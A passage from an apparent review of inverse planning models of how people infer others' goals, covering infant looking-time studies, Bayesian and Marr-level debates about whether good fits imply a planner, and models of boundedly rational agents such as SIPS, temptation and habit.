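For example, an outcome with a reward of 5 and a cost of 3 has a utility of 2, while one with a reward of 1 and a cost of 2 has a utility of −1 and is not worth the effort. The observer infers rewards from actions by applying Bayes' rule to this model, as with goals in the maze.

*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether infants reason this way. The infants watched an animated character jump a low barrier to reach a square but refuse to jump a medium one. The same character jumped a medium barrier to reach a triangle but refused a high one. If the low, medium and high jumps take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, the square must be worth between 1 and 2 units to the character, and the triangle between 2 and 3. The character accepted and refused each target equally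 often, so counting its choices would not reveal a preference.

The infants then saw the character on flat ground between the two targets. They looked for 28.4 seconds on average when it went to the square and 21.8 seconds when it went to the triangle, which suggests that they expected it to choose the triangle. Liu and colleagues had not specified in advance which choice the infants would look at longer in this first experiment, but they correctly predicted this in two more experiments. One replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness, to rule out the distance and speed of travel as explanations. The other used gaps of different widths, so that the character never had to climb anything. Across all 80 infants, the average looking time was 27.0 seconds when the character chose the less valued target and 21.6 seconds when it chose the more valued one.

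Liu and colleagues found that a model with general costs and rewards accounted for these results and several earlier findings about infants. Models with only costs, only rewards or particular visual cues could not account for all of them. Looking times are a weaker test than adults' ratings, because they show which of two events infants found less expected but not how probable infants thought each event was. The infants were too young to perform these jumps and climbs themselves, but Liu and colleagues allow that the infants may have learned about effort by lifting their arms, keeping their balance or watching other people.

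### Relationships in everyday stories

In the experiments with mazes and trucks, the researchers decide which actions are possible and how much effort each one takes. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) tried to relax this restriction by using short written stories. In one, two people at a food truck may walk away, fetch a knife to divide a burrito, or both bite from it. Participants judge how much the two people want the burrito, how close their relationship is, or how hard it would be to get a knife.

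The model adds a social cost to the usual physical one:

cost = effort + risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk measures how much an action exposes two people to each other, and intimacy runs from 0 (a formal relationship) to 1 (a very close one). In this formula, γ sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy increases and is unrelated to changes of goal.

Suppose that sharing bites of a burrito has a risk of 0.8, that γ is 1, and that fetching a knife takes 0.3 units of effort but carries no risk. For two colleagues with an intimacy of 0.1, sharing bites has a penalty of 0.72, so they should fetch the knife. For a couple with an intimacy of 0.9, the penalty is 0.08, so they should share bites. An onlooker who sees two people sharing bites can therefore infer that they are close. If the nearest knife is so far away that fetching it would take 0.9 units of effort, even the colleagues should share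 bites, and the onlooker learns much less about how close the two people are.

People's judgements followed this logic across six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants in total. Biting from the same food raised estimates of intimacy, but by less when the pair were very hungry or had no easy way to divide it. Chen and colleagues fitted the model to 15 of 16 stories at a time and tested it on the one left out. The correlations between the model's predictions and people's judgements of desire and physical effort were 0.991 when participants knew the relationship and 0.987 when they had to infer it. For stories about other kinds of exposure, such as sharing a bed or confiding a secret, the correlation was 0.988. When Chen and colleagues split the participants in half, the two halves' average judgements correlated at about 0.997, which left little room for a model to fit better.

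Two simplified versions of the model served as comparisons. The first left out discomfort, so it could not infer a relationship from an action, and the second included only discomfort, so it could not infer desire. The second did predict that riskier actions would suggest closer relationships, but it missed the effects of hunger and of a distant knife. A more demanding test of the full model used weights from the food stories to predict judgements about the other stories, and the correlation was still 0.977.

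Chen and colleagues calculated the near-perfect fits on averages across both participants and stories. After seeing where their preregistered model went wrong, they also changed it to give certain alternatives more weight in judgements of intimacy and physical effort. Before the inference starts, a language model suggests what else the two people might have done, usually two to four alternatives, and scores every action for effort, risk and how well it achieves the goal. The remaining calculation is a softmax choice among these few actions, with no search through sequences of steps.

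### From judgements to behaviour

These experiments are good evidence about what people expect of others in simple situations. People interpret the same action differently when a wall has a gap, a door is shut or a knife is out of reach, roughly as they would if they assumed that agents act efficiently. The experiments don't settle whether people run a planner to reach these judgements.

A high correlation can make a model look more accurate than it is, partly because many test cases are easy. H reached 0.96 in the first maze experiment using only the latest step. The participants also knew that the dot was heading for one of three places, whereas an onlooker in the street has to think of the possible goals first. The maze models were given the cost of every step, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether people make the same assumptions.

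Correlations also ignore differences of scale. If a model gives three events probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and people give them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the third event probably won't happen according to the model and people are nearly sure it will. Averaging people's judgements can also hide disagreement. If half the participants are certain of A and the other half are certain of B, the average is 0.5 for each, and a model that is undecided between A and B will match that average exactly without matching any participant. Tauber and Steyvers avoided this problem by predicting each student separately.

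The alternative models were fairly weak. Several were versions of the main model without the part that the task required, and the cue models combined a few visual features. None was a neural network trained on a large dataset of behaviour or a planner with limited search, either of which might be harder to beat.

The correlation measures a model's agreement with the participants, so a model that matches them closely will share their mistakes. Even a perfect match would not show that the model predicts real behaviour, because researchers designed the paths in the maze, and the aliens in the third experiment never made the journeys that participants predicted. To measure predictive accuracy, researchers would have to record what real agents do next and score both the model and the human observers against that record.

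Baker and colleagues note that human action is hard to predict and may often be irrational. They offer two explanations for why a simple rational model still fits people's judgements so well. People may be close to optimal at finding their way around, in which case the model should also predict how they move. Or people may think of other agents as simpler than those agents really are, much as their intuitive physics is simpler than the real motion of objects.

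## Does a good fit show that people run a planner?

Baker and colleagues propose that people infer someone else's goals by planning. In their view, the machinery people use to model the world and plan their own actions can also run in reverse, from someone else's actions to the goals behind them. The correlations between their model's answers and people's support this proposal only if similar answers are a sign that the model and people follow similar steps.

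### Marr's three levels

In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr used a cash register to distinguish the problem a system solves from the steps it uses to solve it. The course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* describe the example at three levels. The computational level describes the problem, which is addition, and its rules, such as that adding zero changes nothing and that the order of the numbers does not matter. These rules suit a shop, where someone who buys nothing should pay nothing and the order of the items should not change the bill. The algorithmic level describes the steps. The register adds the rightmost digits first and carries when their sum exceeds 9. The implementation level describes the wires and transistors that carry out these steps.

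Another register could solve the same problem by different steps. It might store the total for every pair of prices from 0 to 99 pence, which takes 10,000 entries, and look up the one it needs without carrying digits. A customer who saw only the receipts could not tell the two registers apart.

Marr's earlier paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), distinguished four levels of description, which it called nearly independent. It held that the problem determines the computation, but that the choice of algorithm also depends on the available mechanisms. We can therefore know what problem a brain solves without knowing which algorithm it uses.

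### From fit to mechanism

The argument that people run a planner might go like this:

1. The inverse planning model predicts people's judgements.
2. The model contains a planner.
3. A model that predicts people's judgements describes the process that produces them.
4. Therefore, people run a planner.

The model contains a planner and predicts people's judgements in the tasks described so far, but this doesn't show that people run a planner, because a model can predict judgements without describing the process behind them. At the fork in the maze, for example, an observer could store four probabilities. An agent that wants A goes around the wall with probability 0.731 and through the gap with probability 0.269. For an agent that wants B, the probabilities are 0.018 and 0.982. When the agent goes around, the observer can use Bayes' rule to calculate a probability of 0.976 that it wants A,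 exactly as in the full model, without doing any planning. The observer might have got the four stored probabilities from a planner long ago, or from counting what hundreds of agents did at this fork.

A simpler observer could skip Bayes' rule and store only the conclusions, that A has probability 0.976 if the agent goes around and B has probability 0.785 if it takes the gap. All three methods give the same answers at the original fork with equal priors, but their answers differ when those conditions change. The table gives the probability of A after the agent goes around.

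| Method | Original fork | Prior for A lowered to 0.1 | Gap bricked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored conclusions | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Four stored probabilities and Bayes' rule | 0.976 | 0.819 | 0.976 |
| Planner and Bayes' rule | 0.976 | 0.819 | 0.5 |

Zednik and Jäkel (2016), in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, make the same point with a simpler task. People sort bars of different lengths into two equally common categories, A and B, which average 10 cm and 12 cm and have the same spread. An observer could use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each category and choose the likelier one, or could call every bar shorter than 11 cm an A and every other bar a B. The two procedures give the same response to every bar. Zednik and Jäkel reject as untenable what they call "Bayesian Realism", the view that a good fit is evidence that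 the brain carries out the calculation in the model.

It is still tempting to conclude from a good fit that people run a planner. Xue and Rahnev (2026) suggest in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition* that readers take Bayesian models to describe algorithms because most models in cognitive science do claim to describe them.

### Does generalising require a planner?

A better argument starts from people's flexibility. In the maze experiments, people's answers changed with the walls and the goals, roughly as the planner's did. Infants are flexible too. In a review of the infant research, Baker and colleagues point out that infants who know any two of the action, the goal and the surroundings can infer the third. For instance, if a shape jumps on its way to a target and a screen hides the ground beneath it, they expect an obstacle behind the screen. A table with four entries cannot match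 this flexibility, since it gives the wrong answer when someone bricks up the gap and has no entry for a new goal C. A planner can handle both changes, so perhaps the best explanation of people's flexibility is that they have one.

This argument is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on the alternatives. It works well against small tables but less well against simple rules. Suppose B lies straight behind the gap, and an observer follows the rule that if an agent turns away from a clear straight path to a goal, that is probably not its goal. When the gap is open and the agent goes around, the observer infers that B is probably not the goal. When the gap is bricked up, the rule doesn't apply, so the observer has no reason to favour A. The observer can use the same rule with new walls and new goals without searching through sequences of steps. The rule fails when the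 shortcut has a bend in it, because the observer sees no straight path to the goal even though a quick route exists.

People might also use a learned function instead of a planner. A system trained on thousands of mazes might learn to map a picture of a maze and a goal directly to the probability of each action, and it would then handle many wall layouts it had never seen. The evidence that people generalise is therefore a good reason to reject memorised answers for particular scenes, but a planner is only one of several mechanisms that could explain it.

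### The dispute over Bayesian models

Psychologists have argued about this gap between fit and mechanism for Bayesian models of the mind in general. Zednik and Jäkel review the main criticisms. Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2011) attacked what they called Bayesian Fundamentalism, the view that researchers can explain behaviour at the computational level alone. They warned that psychology could return towards behaviourism, which had no place for mental mechanisms. Nick Chater and others replied in the same year that nobody held this view. They said Bayesian modellers were studying several levels that constrain one another, starting with the computational level.

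Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis (2012) objected that modellers can adjust a Bayesian model to fit almost any result, which makes it a "just-so story". Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2013, 2015) added that researchers use "optimal" and "rational" in too many senses for the words to explain much. In reply to Bowers and Davis, Thomas Griffiths and others (2012) argued that the Bayesian approach is a framework for asking why the mind works as it does, not a hypothesis about algorithms. On that view, the framework can't be called false, but a good fit also doesn't reveal the steps people's minds follow.

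The criticism that inverse planning is too flexible has some merit, since the best value of β and the best goal prior both differed between the maze experiments. Zednik and Jäkel call such adjustments "tweaks" and note that the field has no agreed standard for when to use them. But some predictions stay the same under all such adjustments. For instance, once the gap is bricked up, going around favours neither goal, whatever β is. If people still took going around as evidence for A, that would count against the planner.

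Griffiths, Falk Lieder and Noah Goodman (2015) proposed a way to get from Marr's computational level to his algorithmic level. Researchers start with the ideal solution, consider how much time and memory different algorithms would need, and look for the one with the best trade-off between accuracy and effort. On this reasoning, someone who watches hundreds of agents at the same fork should store the action probabilities, because planning again would take effort without improving accuracy, while someone who sees a new maze every minute should plan or use a rule that generalises. The result depends on which algorithms the researchers think of and how much effort they assume each one takes. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman described their analysis as lying between Marr's levels. Zednik and Jäkel find this confusing, because the computational level already covers what a system does and why, the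 algorithmic level covers how, and they see no question left for a level in between.

Zednik and Jäkel treat Bayesian modelling as a strategy for finding hypotheses about algorithms. One of its methods, which they call the push-down heuristic, is to suppose that the brain performs the same calculation the modeller used to define the ideal answer. The suggestion that people run their planning machinery in reverse is a clear case of this. The heuristic is useful because good hypotheses are hard to find, but the resulting hypothesis still needs its own evidence. They also say that researchers prefer some hypotheses over others because they could apply to many tasks. The 11 cm rule works only for those bars, whereas Bayes' rule works almost anywhere. A planner has the same advantage over a table, though it is not certain that the brain uses general methods rather than a collection of special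 ones.

The strategy does sometimes help identify the algorithm people use. Zednik and Jäkel cite work by Adam Sanborn and others (2010), who compared three ways of approximating the ideal solution to a task in which people sort objects into categories. One was a particle filter, which keeps a limited number of hypotheses and updates them as each new object arrives. Because it can drop a hypothesis early and never recover it, its answers depend on the order of the objects. People's answers also depended on the order, in ways that favoured the particle filter. All three algorithms approximate the same ideal solution, so the researchers distinguished them by their errors.

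### Is goal inference too hard to compute?

Another objection is that nobody could carry out the model's calculation outside the laboratory. Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which no fast general method is known. The time known methods need can grow so steeply that a slightly larger case takes longer than a lifetime. Kwisthout and van Rooij (2013), in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, note that many Bayesian calculations are NP-hard when the inputs are unrestricted, even if only an approximate answer is needed. Yet people usually make the corresponding inferences quickly and easily.

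In *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2013) apply this kind of analysis to inverse planning. They use fixed-parameter tractability to look for features of the problem that make it manageable as long as those features stay small. One example is the number of goals that someone may pursue at once. If a person in a kitchen could have any combination of 20 goals, an observer who checks every combination has 1,048,576 to consider. If nobody pursues more than two goals at a time, the number falls to 211.

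The maze experiments avoid the difficulty because a computer can quickly find every shortest path in such small mazes. People could run the full calculation in mazes and something much more limited in kitchens, and the model would still fit the maze data well.

However, the objection does not favour tables or learned functions over planners. NP-hardness is a property of the problem, so it applies to every algorithm that would solve all cases of it. If people are fast, either the cases they meet have helpful limits, such as few plausible goals, or they get some cases wrong. Both possibilities are compatible with an internal planner. The objection does threaten the view that people weigh every possible goal and plan fully for each.

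### Theory of mind as a programming language

Each inverse planning model covers one situation, such as a student choosing among food trucks. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) propose that people's knowledge about minds, their theory of mind, is like a small programming language in which all these models can be written. Their example is memo, an existing language with commands such as "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "chooses".

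In an example from Chandra and colleagues, Ali picks a bar by softmax choice, weighing quality against distance, and Zoe wants to meet him but doesn't know where he is. Suppose there are two bars and Ali goes to the better one for him with probability 0.73. Zoe should go there too, and will meet him about 73% of the time. In a general-purpose probabilistic language, a natural way to write this program makes them meet nearly every time, because nothing prevents Zoe's choice from depending on Ali's actual location, which she doesn't know. Memo rejects that program as incoherent. Chandra and colleagues argue that such restrictions are what make memo a model of a theory of mind.

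The strongest evidence comes from children. Removing "thinks" and a related command, "observes", from the language leaves a smaller one that can represent what people know and want but not what they falsely believe. Three-year-olds who find a pencil in a sweet box tend to predict that a friend who has not looked inside will expect a pencil. The smaller language can only produce the same prediction, because it has no way to represent the friend as having different information about the box from the observer. It can still represent someone who likes broccoli when the observer prefers crackers, a difference that young children also understand.

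This evidence concerns which distinctions a mind can draw, and to that extent it bears on representation, which Marr placed at the algorithmic level. But other representations could produce the same errors, and the evidence provides little information about the steps the mind follows. The rules for rational choice and belief updating are in memo's compiler, which translates memo code into calculations. Chandra and colleagues consider it an advantage that engineers can rebuild the compiler without users noticing. The same memo program would give the same answers whether the compiler searched afresh for every question or looked up stored results.

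They also observe that "knows" runs faster than an equivalent program using "thinks", and that 24 published memo models use "knows" 87 times and "thinks" 43 times. They relate this to evidence that people grasp knowledge before belief. But the counts describe what cognitive scientists write, and the speed difference is a property of one piece of software. Timing people as they judge what someone knows and what someone thinks would be a more direct test.

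In another demonstration, a language model writes the memo program. Given a story about Travis, who lives in San Diego and buys a plane ticket to visit a friend at a University of California campus, the model produces a table rating how worthwhile it would be to drive, take the train or fly to each campus. Memo then infers from the plane ticket that the friend probably does not study at nearby Irvine. The inference uses rational choice and Bayes' rule, but the only "planning" is the language model's table of numbers.

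### Data that could separate the algorithms

Xue and Rahnev recommend testing algorithms on tasks simple enough to have few plausible models, under enough conditions that those models make different predictions. For judgements about the tilt of a striped patch, they suggest combining four priors, four reward schemes and four levels of contrast, for 64 conditions in total. They cite studies of confidence as a sign that such tests can work. When people rate how sure they are of what they saw, models based on the strength of the evidence have fitted better than models that apply Bayes' rule. Xue and Rahnev call these findings preliminary, and two of the three studies they cite are their own. A similar experiment on goals could vary the priors, the walls and the effort of each step.

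Response times would help show whether people run a planner, because an observer who searches for routes while judging should take longer when there are more routes. An observer who plans once and stores the result should be slow only on the first judgement in each new maze. Complicated mazes also take longer to look at, so researchers would need a control task on the same pictures, such as counting the gaps.

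A second task that occupies memory, such as remembering a string of digits, should interfere with planning more than with looking up a stored answer. If someone who has watched many agents at the open gap mistakenly keeps favouring A after the gap is bricked up, but only while remembering digits, they are probably using stored probabilities in place of a planner during the memory task.

Errors can also reveal that people are approximating, even when they have unlimited time. When people watch several journeys by an alien with a fixed goal, exact Bayesian inference gives the same final answer whatever the order of the journeys. If people's final answers depended on the order, that would suggest they use something like a particle filter. Similarly, an observer who relies on clear straight paths would make errors when a shortcut has a bend in it.

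Transfer is the hardest test for stored answers. Suppose the gap is bricked up and the observer then learns that this alien can climb over the bricks for 3 extra units of effort. With β = 1 and equal priors, a planner now gives A a probability of 0.785 when the alien goes around, instead of 0.5, because an alien that wanted B would probably have climbed. If a person adjusted at once, without having seen anything climb, it would be hard to explain with a table. A learned function might still make the same adjustment if its training had included enough climbing. Researchers can check a machine's training data, but they have no record of everything an adult has watched other people do.

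## Can observers make sense of agents who plan badly?

In the maze model of Baker and colleagues, the agent's planner evaluates every route correctly, and the agent makes mistakes only because its softmax choice rule sometimes selects a worse step. People who leave for work without their keys make a different kind of mistake. They follow a bad plan, and each step makes sense given that plan.

### Mistakes as random slips

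Suppose a woman walks ten steps towards the bus stop, remembers her keys and goes back for them. Each step away from the keys adds two steps to her trip, one out and one back. If she can only walk on or turn back at each point, softmax choice with β = 1 gives each wrong step a probability of 0.119, and ten in a row a probability of less than one in a billion. An observer who uses this model will prefer almost any other explanation. But forgetting the keys is a single mistake that explains all ten steps.

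Softmax choice does even worse with mistakes that the agent cannot undo. If an agent uses its last key on the wrong door, it can no longer reach its goal. The action's value is then negative infinity, so the formula gives it a probability of zero, and the observer rules out the goal the agent was pursuing.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) add in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* that softmax choice ignores how hard it is to work out an action's value. In their example, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one but settles for the blue one when the way to the orange star is harder to work out. The best route to the orange star is no longer than when it was easy to work out, so softmax choice gives the same probabilities in both cases.

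Researchers still use softmax choice despite these problems. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) applies it to the estimated costs of optimal plans. The goal recogniser in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) also treats optimal plans as the most rational.

### An agent with a search budget

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) move the randomness from the agent's actions to its planning. Their agent is boundedly rational, meaning it can do only a limited amount of search and may therefore act on partial or mistaken plans.

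The budget is the largest number of states that the agent examines before it acts. The agent draws it from a negative binomial distribution with parameters r and q. After each state, the agent either carries on, with probability q, or feels like giving up, and it stops searching the r-th time it feels like giving up. With q = 0.95 and r = 2, the average budget is 38 states. Budgets around 19 are the most common, and very short or very long searches are less likely.

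Within this budget, the agent runs a noisy version of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* gives each state a score,

f(s) = c(s) + h(s)

where c(s) is the cost of getting to state s and h(s) is a heuristic, or quick estimate, of the remaining cost to the goal. A square that is four steps from the start and looks three steps from the gem scores 7. Ordinary A* always examines the state with the lowest score next. The noisy version chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ). If γ is 0.1, a state that scores one point lower than another is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen. If γ is 0.5, it is only about seven times as likely.

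When the budget runs out, the agent follows the path to the last state it chose. That state usually looks promising, but it may be far from the goal. The agent doesn't search again until the path ends or it finds itself in a state that the plan did not cover. It then gets a new budget.

The observer uses a particle filter called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). Each hypothesis combines a goal with a partial plan, such as "it wants the blue gem and will go three squares left". The algorithm starts by drawing goals from the prior and running the noisy search to get a plan for each. After every action, it lowers the weight of hypotheses that predicted something else, and it reruns the search only for hypotheses whose plans have run out. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight on hypotheses with that goal.

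When most of the weight rests on a few hypotheses, SIPS drops weak ones and copies strong ones. An optional step brings back goals that SIPS dropped too early. It proposes goals close to the agent's current position and replans from about the point where a hypothesis stopped matching the agent's path. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues needed this step to handle badly failed plans.

### A wasted key

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS in a maze with three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and is then used up. In one example, the agent wants the blue gem. It picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem, ignores two more keys at the bottom of the maze and unlocks the first door on the way to the blue gem. It then has no key for the next door and can no longer reach any gem.

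SIPS spreads its probability across all three gems when the agent picks up the first key. It rules out the red gem when the agent walks past that gem's door, and infers that the blue gem is the goal by the time the agent uses its key. SIPS can make this inference because the heuristic ignores doors when it measures distance through the maze. A short search therefore tends to end near the blue gem, and an agent that follows the resulting path will waste its key.

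Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent opens this door too early in 30% of searches if it wants the blue gem and in 1% if it wants the red one. With equal priors, an observer who sees the agent open the door too early should infer that it wants the blue gem with probability 0.30 / 0.31, or about 0.97. If the observer instead assumed a perfect planner, which would never make this mistake under either goal, both likelihoods would be zero and Bayes' rule would leave the probability of each goal undefined.

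The main alternative was Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (BIRL), which plans fully for each goal and adds softmax noise to the actions, much as the original maze model does. It gave the red gem a higher probability, partly because it discounted future rewards and the red gem took less time to reach. Its probabilities stopped changing once the agent had used the key. A method adapted from Ramírez and Geffner's work returned to equal probabilities for all three gems.

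### Accuracy, speed and human judgements

The table gives the share of problems in which each method ranked the true goal highest halfway through the agent's path, followed by the average computing time per step. In the other tasks, a taxi carries a passenger, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, and an intruder attacks a set of computer servers. The "oracle" version of BIRL was given in advance the states the agents would visit and concentrated its planning on them, which a real observer could not do.

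| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | BIRL | Oracle BIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.56 (2.6 s) | 0.42 (0.2 s) | 0.44 (0.1 s) |
| Keys and gems | 3 | 0.74 (0.9 s) | 0.33 (154 s) | 0.60 (7 s) |
| Block words | 5 | 0.84 (4.2 s) | 0.49 (64 s) | 0.80 (2.1 s) |
| Server attacks | 20 | 0.87 (28 s) | 0.05 (1,069 s) | 1.00 (6 s) |

BIRL did no better than chance on the keys and servers tasks because its planner had not finished computing the state values. Those results show that full planning is too slow in large problems, but they are weak evidence about whether BIRL's account of mistakes is wrong. In the taxi task, which was small enough for full planning, BIRL had overtaken SIPS by the three-quarter point (0.92 against 0.67).

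The method adapted from Ramírez and Geffner was generally the most accurate, although it took up to 30 times as long per step as SIPS. Most of the tasks did not allow irreversible failures, which are that method's main weakness. SIPS also had an advantage, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated the imperfect paths with the same kind of agent that SIPS assumes. On paths produced by five people, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79% of the keys-and-gems problems and 73% of the block problems three-quarters of the way through.

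SIPS also matched human observers better than oracle BIRL did. Across ten keys-and-gems paths, six of them inefficient or failed, its answers correlated at 0.89 with people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for oracle BIRL. In one path, the agent went past a key it needed for the blue gem and had to turn back. People and SIPS switched their guess to the blue gem, but BIRL still gave the yellow gem a high probability, because softmax noise makes it fairly likely that an agent will undo its own steps. This was only a pilot study, with eight participants according to the main text and five according to the supplement.

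### Wrong goals, wrong plans and slips

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger comparison with two more kinds of mistake. The agent can temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, for instance by trying to spell "paer" when it means "pear". It can also slip while carrying out a good plan, such as by dropping a block in the wrong place.

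The analysis included 18 people who watched keys-and-gems videos and 27 who watched an agent stack blocks. In one video, the agent used its key too early on a door in front of the red gem. As soon as the door opened, people inferred that the agent wanted the red gem, although they knew it would never get there. The full model made the same inference, while the softmax model shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach. When another agent spelled "paer", people inferred that its goal was "pear". The softmax model rated "reap" as more likely, which took fewer moves to spell from there.

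Across all the videos, the full model correlated best with people's judgements, at 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the blocks. However, models with only action noise fitted slightly better for slips in the maze. The softmax model also did well on short-sighted plans in the block task, probably because the agent needed only one or two moves to correct them. A single wrong step is not very unlikely under softmax choice, so the softmax model does poorly mainly when mistakes are long or irreversible.

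The "pear" result does not require the observer to plan. Someone who compared the tower with each word letter by letter would also choose "pear", which has two letters in the right place, over "reap", which has none. Participants in the block task were poor at describing what had gone wrong, and correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. Alanqary and colleagues conclude that people can infer a goal accurately without consciously recognising the mistake.

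### False beliefs and temptation

Some mistakes are systematic, so an agent can make the same one every day. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) give the example of a smoker who wants to quit. A model that treats mistakes as random may correctly predict that the smoker will have another cigarette and still get the smoker's values wrong.

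Their agents may have false beliefs and may also discount the future hyperbolically. In a simple version, a reward d steps away is worth its full value divided by 1 + d. Suppose a woman is seven steps from a vegetarian café worth 10 to her, and she will pass a donut shop worth 6 after four steps. At the start, the café is worth 10/8 = 1.25 and the donut 6/5 = 1.2, so she sets off for the café. One step from the donut shop, the donut is worth 6/2 = 3 and the café only 10/5 = 2, so she goes in.

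Evans and colleagues call an agent Naive if it plans as though its future self will share its present preferences. A Sophisticated agent foresees that it will be tempted and may take a longer route to avoid the donut shop. Both agents plan, but the Naive one mispredicts its own later choices. An observer who sees only the final choice may conclude that the Naive agent prefers donuts, but its route suggests that it set out for the café.

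In the first experiment, 120 people who already had evidence that the agent preferred the café rated temptation as the best explanation of both routes. In the second, people without that evidence wrote their own explanations and more often mentioned preferences or false beliefs, such as not knowing that another branch of the donut shop was closer. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation.

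In the third experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose the donut shop twice and take the long way to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of participants chose the café. With a margin of error of seven points, that result is compatible with an even split. Still, if participants had only counted the agent's choices, most of them would have chosen the donut shop.

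### Agents who follow habits

An agent may also act without planning at all. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, tested whether observers allow for this. They showed 264 people a map on which an agent travelled from work to home by the same route either two or eight times. A shortcut then opened. Of those who had seen two journeys, 94% predicted that the agent would take the shortcut, compared with 86% of those who had seen eight.

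The effect of repetition was small and might not reflect a belief about habits, because people who see an agent take a route more often may become more confident that the agent likes it. In two follow-up studies, participants estimated how likely the agent was to miss the shortcut after 5 to 100 days of commuting. Their estimates rose reliably with the number of days only if the instructions mentioned habits.

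Observers may expect too much planning from commuters. Gershman and colleagues cite a study in which people followed a route through a virtual maze nine times, and most then missed half of the shortcuts that became available. The maze and commuting tasks differ too much for a comparison to show how large the observers' error is.

People attributed habits more readily in a story about a man who knows that the door of his new office will jam if he turns the knob counter-clockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it on a scale from 0 (definitely counter-clockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average prediction was 83 if the knobs at his home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned counter-clockwise. In another experiment with counter-clockwise knobs at home, the average was 33 if he acted at once and 64 if he hesitated first. Participants also expected more habitual errors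 when he had a lot on his mind. The instructions never mentioned habits, so people can attribute them without being prompted.

Attributing an action to habit also changes what observers infer about the agent's goals. In one version, the man jammed the door and trapped a colleague inside. When he was used to turning knobs that way, 32 of 41 participants explained the action as a habit, and only one thought he wanted to trap the colleague. An observer who assumed that every action was planned would have to look for a goal that jamming the door served.

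### Inferring how far an agent looks ahead

Agents differ in how much they plan, so an observer could try to infer an agent's search budget along with its goal. Jacob and colleagues do this with a latent inference budget model. It uses algorithms that can stop at any time and still return an answer. A search that looks 20 steps ahead has already looked 1, 2 and 3 steps ahead, so one run gives the predicted behavior for each of those budgets. The model then finds the budgets that best explain the observed actions.

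In a maze with five exits, this model predicted 44% of simulated agents' next actions, compared with 20% for a softmax model. The test favoured this model because the simulated agents had limited search budgets, as it assumes. In a game where a human speaker described one of three colours to a listener, the budget was the number of rounds of reasoning the speaker and listener did about each other. Inferring this budget made almost no difference, and every version identified about 83% or 84% of the colours correctly.

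Jacob and colleagues also predicted human chess moves. A neural network that imitated human moves without searching was right 42.1% of the time. Adding a fixed amount of search raised this to 43.6%, and fitting the amount to players of different strengths raised it to 44.2%. The inferred amounts of search were larger for stronger players and for games with more time per move, as expected if they measure planning. But the network already predicted most of the same moves without search, and adding search improved its accuracy by only about two percentage points.

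A newer study, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), found a larger gain in tasks that require quick decisions. It analysed how 52 people crossed a simulated road and, using public data from Lee and others (2024), how 47 people overtook cars on a simulated highway. The study's program learns a single reward function and several policies that look different distances ahead, then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation. It predicted 64.7% of actions in the crossing task and 71.8% in the driving task, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes planning over the full horizon. The program describes people as planners with limited foresight, but it learns its policies during training and uses those cached policies to make predictions.

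These studies test how well programs predict people, not whether human observers estimate one another's budgets. Their results are also ambiguous because, as Kim and colleagues point out, the same behaviour can fit several combinations of rewards and planning. A driver who ignores a gap in the next lane may dislike changing lanes or may not have looked far enough ahead to see the benefit. More observations of the same kind may not settle which is true. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) therefore looks for environments that reveal an agent's planning limits. In robotics, *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers the intention behind a few demonstrations while allowing for limited planning in both the choice of tasks and the detailed movements.

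### Predicting a weak planner

If an agent plans badly, giving the observer a better planner can make its predictions worse. A chess expert who predicts a beginner's moves by searching ten moves ahead will expect moves that the beginner never finds. The observer needs a planner that makes the same mistakes as the agent's, or some other way to predict those mistakes. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' block-stacking tests, SIPS ranked the agent's intended word first in 77% of problems when it assumed the agent's own heuristic, but in only 33% when it assumed a cruder one.

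The weaker the agent's planner, the easier it is to replace with a rule. With a budget of one state, the noisy search amounts to stepping towards whichever neighbouring square looks closest to the goal. An observer could apply that rule without searching, so the rule would be a planner approximation. The rule "it heads for the gem it wants and ignores the doors" would predict the wasted key about as well as SIPS does. The same rule would fail for an agent with a larger budget, which sometimes walks away from the gem to fetch a second key.

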